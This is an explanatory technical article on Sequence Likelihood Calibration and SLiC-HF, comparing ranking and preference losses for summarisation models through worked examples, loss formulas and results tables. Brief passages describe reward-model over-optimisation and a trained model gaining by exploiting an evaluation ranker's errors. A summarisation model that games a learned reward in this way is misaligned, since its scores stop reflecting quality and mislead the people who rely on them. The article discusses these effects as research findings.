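# Sequence Likelihood Calibration and how preference losses compare on summarisation

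## Background: summarisation models, likelihood and preference data

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) trains a language model on pairs of outputs to make the better output in each pair more probable than the worse one by a set margin. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced it as a third stage of training, after pretraining and fine-tuning. A 2023 version, SLiC-HF, takes its pairs from human preferences and belongs to the same family of preference losses as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Much of the evidence on SLiC comes from summarisation tasks.

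### The likelihood of a whole summary

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the document and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole summary y for a document x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

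The sequence likelihood of a summary is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of "dog bites man" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the likelihood of the summary is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, so the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.22 = −1.83. If the same model gives "man bites dog" a likelihood of 0.08, its log-likelihood is −2.53. Preference losses act on gaps in log-likelihood. Here the gap is about 0.7, which means that the first summary is twice as probable as the second.

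Each additional token multiplies a summary's likelihood by a number below one, so, other things being equal, longer summaries are less likely regardless of their quality. For example, a 40-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a likelihood of less than one in a million (a log-likelihood of about −14.3).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to assign a higher log-likelihood to the reference text, which is the human-written summary paired with each document in a dataset. The loss for one document is −log P(reference | x). It would be 1.83 in the example above, and it falls towards zero as the probabilities of the three tokens approach one.

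Most datasets have only one reference summary per document. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a one-point target, because a model with zero loss would give all its probability to the reference and none to any other summary, even though many others might be just as good. The loss also contains no term that compares two imperfect summaries. Zhao and colleagues observe that if each document had many references, their relative frequencies could supply an ordering. With one reference, the model's ordering of all other summaries depends on how it happens to generalise.

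Likelihood is a poor guide to the quality of a model's own summaries, at least in the case that Liu and colleagues measured. They took BART, a pretrained model that was a standard base for summarisation at the time, and had it generate several candidate summaries for each of a set of news articles. They picked the best and worst candidates by ROUGE, a score for word overlap with the reference text. The best averaged 54.0 on ROUGE-1 and the worst 33.5, yet BART gave the better candidate the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After training with a loss that compares candidates, the figure was 79.6%, so a model of this kind can learn the ordering if it is trained to do so.

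A second cause, exposure bias, adds to the problem. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from correct reference text, but when it generates, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. This mismatch makes likelihoods least reliable on the texts that a ranking would have to compare.

Before SLiC, practitioners already knew that a model's most likely outputs were not always its best. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and looks for the most likely complete one, but widening the search past a certain point makes the text worse. Practitioners used workarounds such as dividing the log-likelihood by a power of the length or blocking repeated phrases.

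"Calibration" in SLiC's name refers to this problem. A model is calibrated in SLiC's sense if its likelihoods rank outputs by quality. It could give every candidate summary a minuscule probability and still count as calibrated, provided the better candidates had larger ones. In most of machine learning, the word instead means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

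### What reference texts are worth

Even a model that imitated its references perfectly would be no better than they are. The best-known datasets take their references from text published with news articles, not from summaries commissioned by researchers. CNN/DailyMail pairs roughly 287,000 training articles from the two news sites with the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduces XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles that uses each article's single introductory sentence as its summary.

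Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked people to rate these references alongside summaries from various models. On XSum, raters judged only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 57% of summaries from Pegasus, a model fine-tuned on that dataset, and 97% of those from an instruction-tuned GPT-3 given no examples. When the GPT-3 model was given five XSum references as examples in its prompt, its score dropped to 77%. An XSum reference is a sentence that introduces the story and often contains facts that are not in the body, so a model that learns to write such sentences also learns to add facts.

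CNN/DailyMail has a milder form of the same defect. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their labellers gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary 5.54. The three sentences are about half as long again as the reference, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length. The researchers then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the reference scored furthest below the three sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because it was written for readers who had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information absent from the article.

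When SLiC appeared, most summarisation models learned from scraped references like those in CNN/DailyMail and XSum. These references are weak, but that does not show that people write worse summaries than models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), human annotators ranked the human-written references of five other datasets above the output of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

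### Learning from preferences

Preference pairs let a model learn from more than the reference summaries. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. The labeller does not need to be able to write a better summary than either.

To learn from such labels one needs a link between choices and quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each output has a numerical score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

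P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, then trained it to minimise −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over tens of thousands of human comparisons. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above the rejected one.

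Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards summaries with high scores. The usual algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model gains from moving far in any one update. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score:

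R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x)]

Here P is the model in training and P_SFT is a frozen copy of the SFT model, used as the reference model (unrelated to the reference text). The average log-ratio over the summaries that P writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training doubles a summary's probability, the log-ratio is 0.69, and the deduction is about 0.035 with the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used.

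The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. When the OpenAI researchers optimised increasingly strongly against an early reward model, labellers at first preferred the resulting summaries. With further optimisation, quality fell, and eventually higher reward was associated with worse summaries.

RLHF with PPO takes a lot of memory and compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that must be in memory at once: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. Each update also needs freshly generated text. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. SLiC-HF and DPO both aim for the same result with a simpler training setup.

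### The Reddit TL;DR data

Reddit users sometimes add a one- or two-line summary to a long post, labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered an existing dataset of about three million such posts down to 123,169 whose TL;DRs are 24 to 48 tokens long. They chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships.

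The team also collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of the posts. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Two labellers comparing the same pair agreed 72% of the time. The summaries included the posters' own TL;DRs, outputs from SFT models of several sizes and from models after PPO, and the highest-scoring of several samples from one model. A new model trained directly on these pairs therefore learns largely from other models' writing, which matters for several of the comparisons between losses.

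The data became the usual test of preference losses for fairly practical reasons. OpenAI released the comparisons, so other groups could try a new loss without hiring labellers. Copying the opening sentences works well for summarising news but badly for Reddit posts. There was also a strong published result to beat. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) reused the posts, the comparisons and the stored outputs of the OpenAI models, so they could compare their method with PPO without reimplementing it.

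### How researchers measure a summary

ROUGE is the oldest of the common measures and takes the least computation. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference text, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Papers usually report each on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so "man bites dog" gets a perfect score against the reference "dog bites man".

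ROUGE is also only as good as the reference. Zhang and colleagues ranked systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings and computed the correlation between the two rankings. It was 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail but −0.27 for faithfulness on XSum, where the references are often unfaithful. One response is to replace the references, as *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does by scoring small models against summaries written by larger ones. The problem is greater for preference training, since a summary that improves on the reference has to differ from it. SLiC-HF treats a fall in ROUGE during training as expected and does not use ROUGE to choose between models.

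Researchers use human judgement as the standard for checking the other measures. Raters either score one summary at a time, on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or choose between summaries side by side. Side-by-side choices give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's output to another's. Human judgements are noisy, and become noisier as the summaries improve. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each predictor agreed with a single labeller in the OpenAI study. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model.

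| Predictor | 1.3B SFT model | 6.7B SFT model | 6.7B model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Log-likelihood under the 6.7B SFT model | 61.9 | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |

The reward model matched the human labels about as well as a second person did. The log-likelihood row supports the BRIO result, with human labels in place of ROUGE. On its own samples (middle column), the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model did barely better than chance. This is again partly a length effect, because the model gave the shorter summary the higher likelihood in roughly three out of four pairs, while labellers slightly preferred the longer one.

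Because human ratings are slow and costly, many experiments report a win rate from a trained ranker instead. Zhao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the TL;DR comparisons to output "A" or "B" given a post and two summaries. It matched the human label on 73.2% of held-out pairs. Their automatic win rate is the percentage of a system's summaries that this ranker places above the reference text. This evaluation is circular in some of their experiments because the same ranker also labels the training pairs, so a model can gain by exploiting the ranker's errors as well as by writing better summaries. Length is a likely source of such errors. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time.

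The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model with the document and the competing summaries and ask it which is best. This needs no training data and uses a judge separate from the ranker that labelled the pairs, but the judge can be biased towards summaries in a certain position and towards text like its own. In their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues excluded each model's rankings of its own summaries and averaged those of the other four. The prompted judges then preferred the human references in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than the human annotators had. This result is reassuring about prompted judges as a group under careful conditions, but a win rate from a single prompted model without such controls deserves less trust.

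## The 2022 method: ranking a model's own outputs by likeness to a reference text

The 2022 version of SLiC needs no human judgements. It reuses the reference texts from fine-tuning. The model writes several summaries of each training document, and further training makes the ones that resemble the reference text more probable than the others. Zhao and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps:

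1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on documents paired with reference texts.
2. Use the fine-tuned model to write several candidate summaries of every training document (15 in their experiments).
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the document's reference text.
4. Continue training from the fine-tuned weights, on a loss that compares the candidates' likelihoods with their scores.

The loss in step 4 has two parts:

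L = L_cal + λ L_reg

The calibration loss L_cal puts the candidates in order. The regularisation loss L_reg keeps the model close to what it learned in fine-tuning, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Step 2 happens only once, so the method takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new text throughout training. However, the candidates come from the fine-tuned model, so they go out of date as the weights change.

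### Similarity in the model's hidden states

Zhao and colleagues scored the candidates using the model's own internal representations instead of ROUGE, the obvious choice, because they wanted to avoid training on the metric they would later report. Before a language model computes the probabilities for the next token, it represents the text so far as a long vector of numbers, its hidden state. Tokens used in similar ways tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, and equals 1 when they are the same.

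The calculation compares short spans of n tokens in the candidate with spans of the same length in the reference text:

- Precision, Pₙ: for each span in the candidate, find the most similar span in the reference text, then average these best similarities.
- Recall, Rₙ: for each span in the reference text, find the most similar span in the candidate, then average.
- Fₙ = 2PₙRₙ / (Pₙ + Rₙ), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

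The similarity score s is the sum of Fₙ for spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. Suppose a candidate's three tokens have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the reference text's four tokens have best matches of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.7 and F₁ is about 0.75. Recall is lower than precision because the candidate has no close match for the fourth reference token.

The formula follows BERTScore, an earlier metric that compares single tokens using the hidden states of a separate model, BERT. Using the summarisation model's hidden states instead avoids running a second model. It also makes the score depend on the document, because those states depend on it.

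On four summarisation datasets, ranking candidates by hidden states worked about as well as ranking them by ROUGE, even though ROUGE was also used to measure the results. Training on the ranked candidates improved the average result over fine-tuning alone by 3.20% with hidden states and 3.26% with ROUGE. A simpler version used token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token regardless of context. It improved the average by only 1.64% and slightly worsened the results on XSum.

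### Four calibration losses

Zhao and colleagues compared four ways of turning the scores into a loss. In the formulas below, y⁺ is the candidate with the higher similarity score and y⁻ is the one with the lower.

**Rank loss** takes two candidates at random and requires the better one to lead by a fixed margin β:

L_rank = max(0, β − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x))

If the better candidate has a log-likelihood of −12, the worse one −9, and β is 10, the loss is 10 + 12 − 9 = 13. Training raises the better candidate's log-likelihood relative to the worse one's until it is 10 higher. The loss is then zero and the pair has no further effect. This is called a hinge loss because its graph bends where it reaches zero. It is a raw hinge loss because it uses the model's log-likelihoods without comparing them with those of a reference model.

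The margin was 10 for the largest models, which requires the better summary to be about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one. For 50-token summaries, this means each token needs to be only about 22% more probable on average.

**Margin loss** replaces the fixed margin with one proportional to the difference in similarity:

L_margin = max(0, β(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x))

Two candidates of nearly equal quality need only a small gap in likelihood, while a good candidate and a bad one need a large gap. Rank loss would require the same gap for both pairs.

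**List-wise rank loss** sorts all the candidates from best to worst and compares every pair. Here i and j are positions in the sorted list:

L_list = Σ max(0, β(j − i) − log P(yᵢ | x) + log P(yⱼ | x)), summed over all pairs with i < j

Neighbouring candidates in the list must be β apart, and the first and fourth must be 3β apart. Fifteen candidates form 105 pairs, so the loss takes more memory than one computed on two candidates at a time.

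**Expected reward loss** has no margin. It divides each candidate's probability by the total for all the candidates, which gives shares that add up to one, and then averages the similarity scores using those shares as weights:

L_reward = −Σᵢ s(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x)

If two candidates have scores of 3 and 2 and shares of 25% and 75%, the weighted average score is 2.25 and the loss is −2.25. The lowest possible loss is −3, when the better candidate has a 100% share. This loss therefore rewards concentrating probability on the best candidate, and the order of the rest matters less as training proceeds.

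Comparing the four losses helps show whether it is useful to know how much better one candidate is than another, and whether it is useful to compare a whole list instead of a pair. Zhao and colleagues tested the losses with a 500-million-parameter version of PEGASUS. Besides CNN/DailyMail and XSum, they used SAMSum, which has about 16,000 chat dialogues with summaries by linguists, and RedditTIFU-long, which has 42,000 informal stories with summaries by the people who posted them (a different collection from OpenAI's TL;DR data). The table gives ROUGE-1 for each dataset. The last column gives the relative gain in a score that combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L across the four datasets.

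| Training | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | RedditTIFU-long | SAMSum | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| Rank | 46.73 | 48.11 | 30.34 | 55.19 | 4.27% |
| Margin | 46.11 | 47.62 | 30.84 | 54.58 | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank | 46.62 | 47.93 | 30.87 | 54.56 | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | 46.49 | 47.77 | 30.99 | 54.42 | 3.47% |

All four losses gave better results than fine-tuning alone. A gain of 4.27% is about 1.4 points on an overall score of 32. Rank loss did best, and Zhao and colleagues concluded from this that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences between them.

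The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Rank loss came last of the four on RedditTIFU-long, and its average lead is small compared with the effect of other settings. The same combination of expected reward loss, hidden-state similarity, cross-entropy regularisation and beam search appears in four groups of experiments, with gains of 3.20%, 3.47%, 3.70% and 3.96%. The groups differ in hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and the spread between them is almost as wide as that between the best and worst losses. A safer conclusion is that a simple loss on pairs does at least as well as the more elaborate ones, and it needs less memory than the two that use a whole list.

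### Staying close to the fine-tuned model

A calibration loss looks only at the relative likelihoods of a few candidates. A model could satisfy it while becoming worse at writing, for instance by making all the candidates less probable and some unrelated text more so. Zhao and colleagues tried two regularisation losses to prevent this, both computed on the reference text ȳ:

L_ce = −Σₜ log P(ȳₜ | ȳ₁ … ȳₜ₋₁, x)

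L_kl = Σₜ KL(P(· | ȳ₁ … ȳₜ₋₁, x) ‖ P_SFT(· | ȳ₁ … ȳₜ₋₁, x))

The first is cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which continues to raise the probability of the reference text. The second compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of the frozen fine-tuned model at every position in the reference text. It penalises any change, even one that makes the reference text more probable. The KL penalty in RLHF instead applies to summaries the model writes during training.

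Rank loss gave an average gain of 4.09% with KL regularisation and 4.06% with cross-entropy regularisation. Without regularisation, the gain was 3.48%, about 85% of the gain with KL.

The choice of starting checkpoint, one of several copies of the model saved during fine-tuning, made more difference. Zhao and colleagues compared choosing it by ROUGE with choosing it by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the reference texts token by token. Starting from the checkpoint with the best perplexity raised the gain from 3.96% to 4.93%, with most of the improvement on CNN/DailyMail.

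How the training candidates were generated mattered less. Beam search gave a gain of 3.70%. Nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones, gave 3.51%. Diverse beam search, which forces groups of candidates to differ from one another, gave 3.26%. Zhao and colleagues ultimately recommended choosing the checkpoint by perplexity, generating candidates with beam search, and using rank loss with KL regularisation.

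### What came from BRIO

Liu and colleagues had already used much of this approach in BRIO, which appeared earlier in 2022. They also had a fine-tuned model write candidates, ranked them against the reference text and trained the model to reproduce the ranking. Their loss is the list-wise rank loss above, except that they divide each candidate's log-likelihood by a power of its length before comparing it with the others. SLiC's version leaves out this length correction, so the comparison of the four losses is not an exact test of BRIO.

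The full methods differ in other ways too. BRIO generates candidates with diverse beam search and ranks them by ROUGE. The version that writes summaries itself also adds the cross-entropy loss. SLiC's recommended version generates candidates with ordinary beam search, scores them by how closely their hidden states match the reference's, compares them two at a time and regularises with KL divergence.

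BRIO had already produced large gains in ROUGE. It raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 for the fine-tuned BART model to 47.78, and on XSum from 47.46 for PEGASUS to 49.07. Generating new candidates with the improved model and training again raised the CNN/DailyMail score to 48.01, an early sign that fresh candidates might help. When Liu and colleagues ranked candidates by BERTScore instead of ROUGE, ROUGE-1 still reached 47.53, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting quirks of ROUGE.

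The two papers report different results for training without regularisation. Liu and colleagues got their best results when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight of the cross-entropy loss, but they report that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate summaries and was useful only for choosing among those written by another model. SLiC without regularisation kept most of its gain. The methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause from these results, but the results do show that one cannot assume a ranking loss is safe without a second term.

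### Effects on decoding

If likelihood tracks quality after calibration, generating more candidates and keeping the most likely one should produce better summaries. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 1 to 20 candidates per document. They used expected reward loss, so the results are not direct evidence about the raw hinge loss. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Model and decoding method | CNN/DailyMail: 1 candidate | 5 | 20 | RedditTIFU-long: 1 candidate | 5 | 20 |
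|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, beam search | 45.11 | 44.78 | 44.33 | 27.78 | 26.88 | 24.10 |
| Calibrated, beam search | 45.72 | 46.72 | 46.90 | 30.00 | 30.25 | 30.02 |
| Fine-tuned, nucleus sampling | 44.09 | 44.43 | 44.25 | 25.33 | 23.80 | 21.87 |
| Calibrated, nucleus sampling | 44.68 | 45.58 | 45.78 | 29.85 | 30.46 | 31.04 |

The nucleus sampling rows are the clearest test because the extra candidates are just more samples from the same model. On RedditTIFU-long, picking the most likely of 20 samples from the fine-tuned model gave a worse summary than taking a single sample. After calibration, picking the most likely sample gave a better summary than taking a single one.

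With beam search, the score on RedditTIFU-long peaked at 10 candidates and then fell by 0.3 points, so Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the improvement with more candidates monotonic. But widening the search no longer caused large losses. Liu and colleagues had already found the same effect with BRIO over a wider range. When they increased the number of candidates from 4 to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail fell from 44.29 to 42.79, while BRIO's rose from 47.78 to 48.23.

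Calibration also made length normalisation almost unnecessary. Without length normalisation, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail dropped from 44.74 to 39.37, while the calibrated model's only dropped from 46.49 to 46.44. This is probably because the similarity score includes recall. A summary that stops too early misses part of the reference text and ranks low, so the model learns to give short summaries less probability.

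Repetition also fell. Zhao and colleagues counted the summaries in which a word or phrase occurred twice in a row. On RedditTIFU-long, 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's summaries had such a repetition when decoded with length normalisation, compared with 0.03% of the calibrated model's summaries decoded without it. Part of this drop comes from removing length normalisation, which encourages repetition. Removing it lowered the fine-tuned model's own rate to 0.26%. Repetition was already rare on the other three datasets.

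### Results for larger models

The benefits persisted in larger models, again using the expected reward loss. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, decoded with beam search with five candidates.

| Parameters | CNN/DailyMail: fine-tuned | Calibrated | XSum: fine-tuned | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 42.92 | 45.12 | 41.87 | 42.88 |
| 200 million | 44.08 | 46.18 | 45.65 | 46.04 |
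| 500 million | 44.78 | 46.55 | 47.26 | 47.88 |
| 2 billion | 45.40 | 47.08 | 48.94 | 49.56 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the calibrated 200-million-parameter model outscored a fine-tuned model ten times its size. But on XSum, each calibrated model scored below the next larger model with fine-tuning alone. Zhao and colleagues saw no obvious sign of diminishing returns as models grew, although the gain from calibration on CNN/DailyMail shrank slightly, from 2.2 points for the smallest model to 1.7 for the largest.

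For their final results, they pretrained the 2-billion-parameter model for longer and used the recommended recipe with the raw hinge loss. On the CNN/DailyMail test set, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97, ROUGE-2 from 21.91 to 24.18 and ROUGE-L from 41.41 to 44.88. The gains on XSum were much smaller, with ROUGE-1 rising from 49.57 to 49.77, ROUGE-2 from 26.77 to 27.09 and ROUGE-L from 41.41 to 42.08. Scores also rose on RedditTIFU-long, SAMSum and four tasks outside summarisation, including writing questions about a passage and turning structured data into sentences.

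These scores matched or exceeded the best published results in 2022. On CNN/DailyMail, SLiC beat BRIO by only 0.2 points of ROUGE-1 and used a model about six times as large. On XSum, it matched the ROUGE-2 score of a 268-billion-parameter model, but fine-tuning alone had already brought the 2-billion-parameter model within 0.4 points of that score.

### Is a summary closer to the reference a better summary?

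These gains are all in likeness to reference texts. Scoring candidates by hidden states reduces the risk that a model will exploit a peculiarity of ROUGE, but both measures still treat the reference text as the ideal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes good reference texts and that these are not always available. This problem affects the SAMSum results least, because linguists wrote that dataset's reference texts specifically to serve as summaries. Rank loss raised the 500-million-parameter model's ROUGE-1 on SAMSum by 1.5 points. The results on CNN/DailyMail and XSum are more doubtful.

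Human ratings of BRIO suggest that a large gain in ROUGE can be hard for readers to notice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, raters gave BRIO and a fine-tuned PEGASUS almost the same scores:

| Rating | CNN/DailyMail: PEGASUS | BRIO | XSum: PEGASUS | BRIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the article | 97% | 94% | 57% | 58% |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 3.93 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 4.68 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.40 | 3.85 | 3.89 |

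The XSum columns are more informative because BRIO's model for that dataset was built on PEGASUS. Training the model to rank candidates raised its ROUGE-1 score by 1.6 points, with no visible benefit to readers.

However, Zhang and colleagues used 100 articles from each dataset, so their study could easily have missed a real difference. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) estimated that when two systems are one to two points apart on a version of ROUGE-1, a human evaluation with 100 articles detects the difference only about 20% of the time, and one with 500 articles about half the time. Their estimates are for a different rating method, in which annotators check whether a summary contains particular facts from the reference text, but small samples make real differences harder to detect with any method.

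A comparison with a prompted model produced a much clearer result. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, collected 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC. They asked people to choose the best and worst of three summaries, with multiple choices allowed. The summaries were written by BRIO, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 and T0, a smaller model trained to follow prompts. A majority chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and BRIO's for 36%. For the BBC articles, the figures were 57% and 20%, and BRIO's summary was chosen as the worst for 56%, often because it contained misleading or incorrect information. On the standard test sets, however, BRIO scored higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE-L, by about 7 points on CNN articles and 20 points on XSum.

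GPT-3 was far larger than BRIO and was trained differently, so this is not evidence against ranking losses as such. It does show that a summary can be closer to these reference texts without being what readers want. Readers' preferences are also flawed. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, annotators who rated summaries without a reference text mostly judged them by what they liked in a summary regardless of the article, and they tended to like longer ones. GPT-3's summaries were longer than BRIO's, which could explain some of the preference for them, but not the factual errors that participants found in BRIO's summaries of BBC articles.

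Likeness to a reference text is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (Adams, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied a BRIO-style loss to long clinical, chemical and biomedical documents. It ranked candidates by a mixture of ROUGE and BERTScore, and trained on four per document. Choosing the four at random improved likeness to the reference on all three datasets. It also raised an automatic measure of faithfulness on average, though that measure fell slightly on the chemical papers. Choosing the candidates with the highest and lowest scores improved likeness slightly more on average, but produced no average gain in faithfulness.

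Whether a ranking loss discourages a model from copying errors in the reference texts seems to depend on how common the errors are. About 3% of the reference summaries in the CNN/DailyMail test set contain the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART learned to copy the phrase and included it in 96 test summaries. BRIO never did, probably because a candidate with the phrase rarely resembled its reference more closely than the other candidates did. In XSum, however, unsupported facts are so common in the references that a summary which adds similar facts can rank above one that sticks to the article.

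One remedy is to keep the loss but change how candidates are ranked. *BRIDO* (2025) ranks each candidate by its similarity to the others. The idea is that a detail the model has invented is unlikely to appear in most of them. SLiC-HF replaces likeness to the reference text with human preferences.

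## The SLiC-HF loss, step by step

SLiC-HF keeps the two-part loss of the 2022 method and changes the source of the ranking. The preferred summary y⁺ is now one that a person, or a model trained on people's choices, picked over the rejected summary y⁻. From the options tested in 2022, Zhao and colleagues took rank loss and cross-entropy regularisation, because both are simple and rank loss suits labels that compare two summaries at a time:

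L = max(0, δ − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x)) − λ log P(y_target | x)

The first term is the raw hinge loss with margin δ. It is zero once the preferred summary's lead, log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x), reaches δ. The second term is the fine-tuning loss on a target summary, weighted by λ.

Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, which requires the preferred summary to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. For two 40-token summaries, that averages only 2.5% more probable per token. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss with a much larger margin. It writes the hinge as max(0, 1 − γ × lead), which has a margin of 1/γ. Its usual γ of 0.05 gives a margin of 20, so the preferred summary has to be about 485 million times as probable, or 65% more probable per token over 40 tokens. The survey *Preference Tuning with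 Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the margin can also vary with the prompt. Two models labelled "SLiC" may therefore have been trained towards quite different margins.

### One pair during training

Suppose the SFT model gives the preferred summary a log-likelihood of −42 and the rejected one −40. With δ = 1, the hinge loss is 1 + 42 − 40 = 3. The table shows how these values change as training continues.

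| Point in training | log P(preferred) | log P(rejected) | Lead | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −42 | −40 | −2 | 3 |
| Later | −40.5 | −41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later still | −40 | −41.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the model already ranks the two summaries correctly, but the lead is only half the required margin, so the hinge term is still positive. In the third row, the lead exceeds the margin, so only the supervised term contributes to the loss. If the target has a log-likelihood of −38 and λ is 0.1, the supervised term adds 3.8 to the loss, regardless of the lead.

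The gradient shows what each training step does. While the lead is below δ, it is

∇L = −∇log P(y⁺ | x) + ∇log P(y⁻ | x) − λ∇log P(y_target | x)

and once the lead is above δ, it is

∇L = −λ∇log P(y_target | x)

Because training moves the weights against the gradient, an active hinge pushes the preferred summary's likelihood up and the rejected one's down. The supervised term pushes the target summary's likelihood up. All three act on the same weights, so they can interfere.

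While the hinge is active, its two gradients each have a weight of 1. A pair that the model ranks badly wrong, as in the first row, gets no more weight than one that is half a point short of the margin. If a rater picked the worse summary by mistake, the weight stays at 1 until the model prefers that summary by the full margin, then drops to 0.

A pair whose hinge term is zero can become active again, because training on other pairs or on the target changes the same weights and may bring the lead back below 1.

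A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is too. If one summary begins "I broke my leg" and the other "I broke my arm", the gradients for "I broke my" cancel because the model predicts the same words from the same context in both. The gradients first differ at "leg" and "arm". Gradients for later words do not cancel exactly, even if the words are identical, because the text before them differs.

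### Direct pairs and sampled pairs

Zhao and colleagues obtained their pairs in two ways. The simpler was to train directly on the roughly 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had released. This requires no new summaries and no ranker, so it takes almost the same work as fine-tuning.

The drawback is that other models wrote most of the summaries in these pairs. The model being trained might never have produced anything like a given rejected summary, in which case lowering that summary's probability corrects a mistake the model wasn't making. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains why summaries kept getting longer as training on direct pairs continued.

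To make sampled-and-ranked pairs, the SFT model generates eight summaries of each post in the fine-tuning set, and a ranker trained on the human comparisons determines which are better. The human labels therefore affect the summarisation model only through the ranker, which was trained on older models' summaries but is used to compare new ones.

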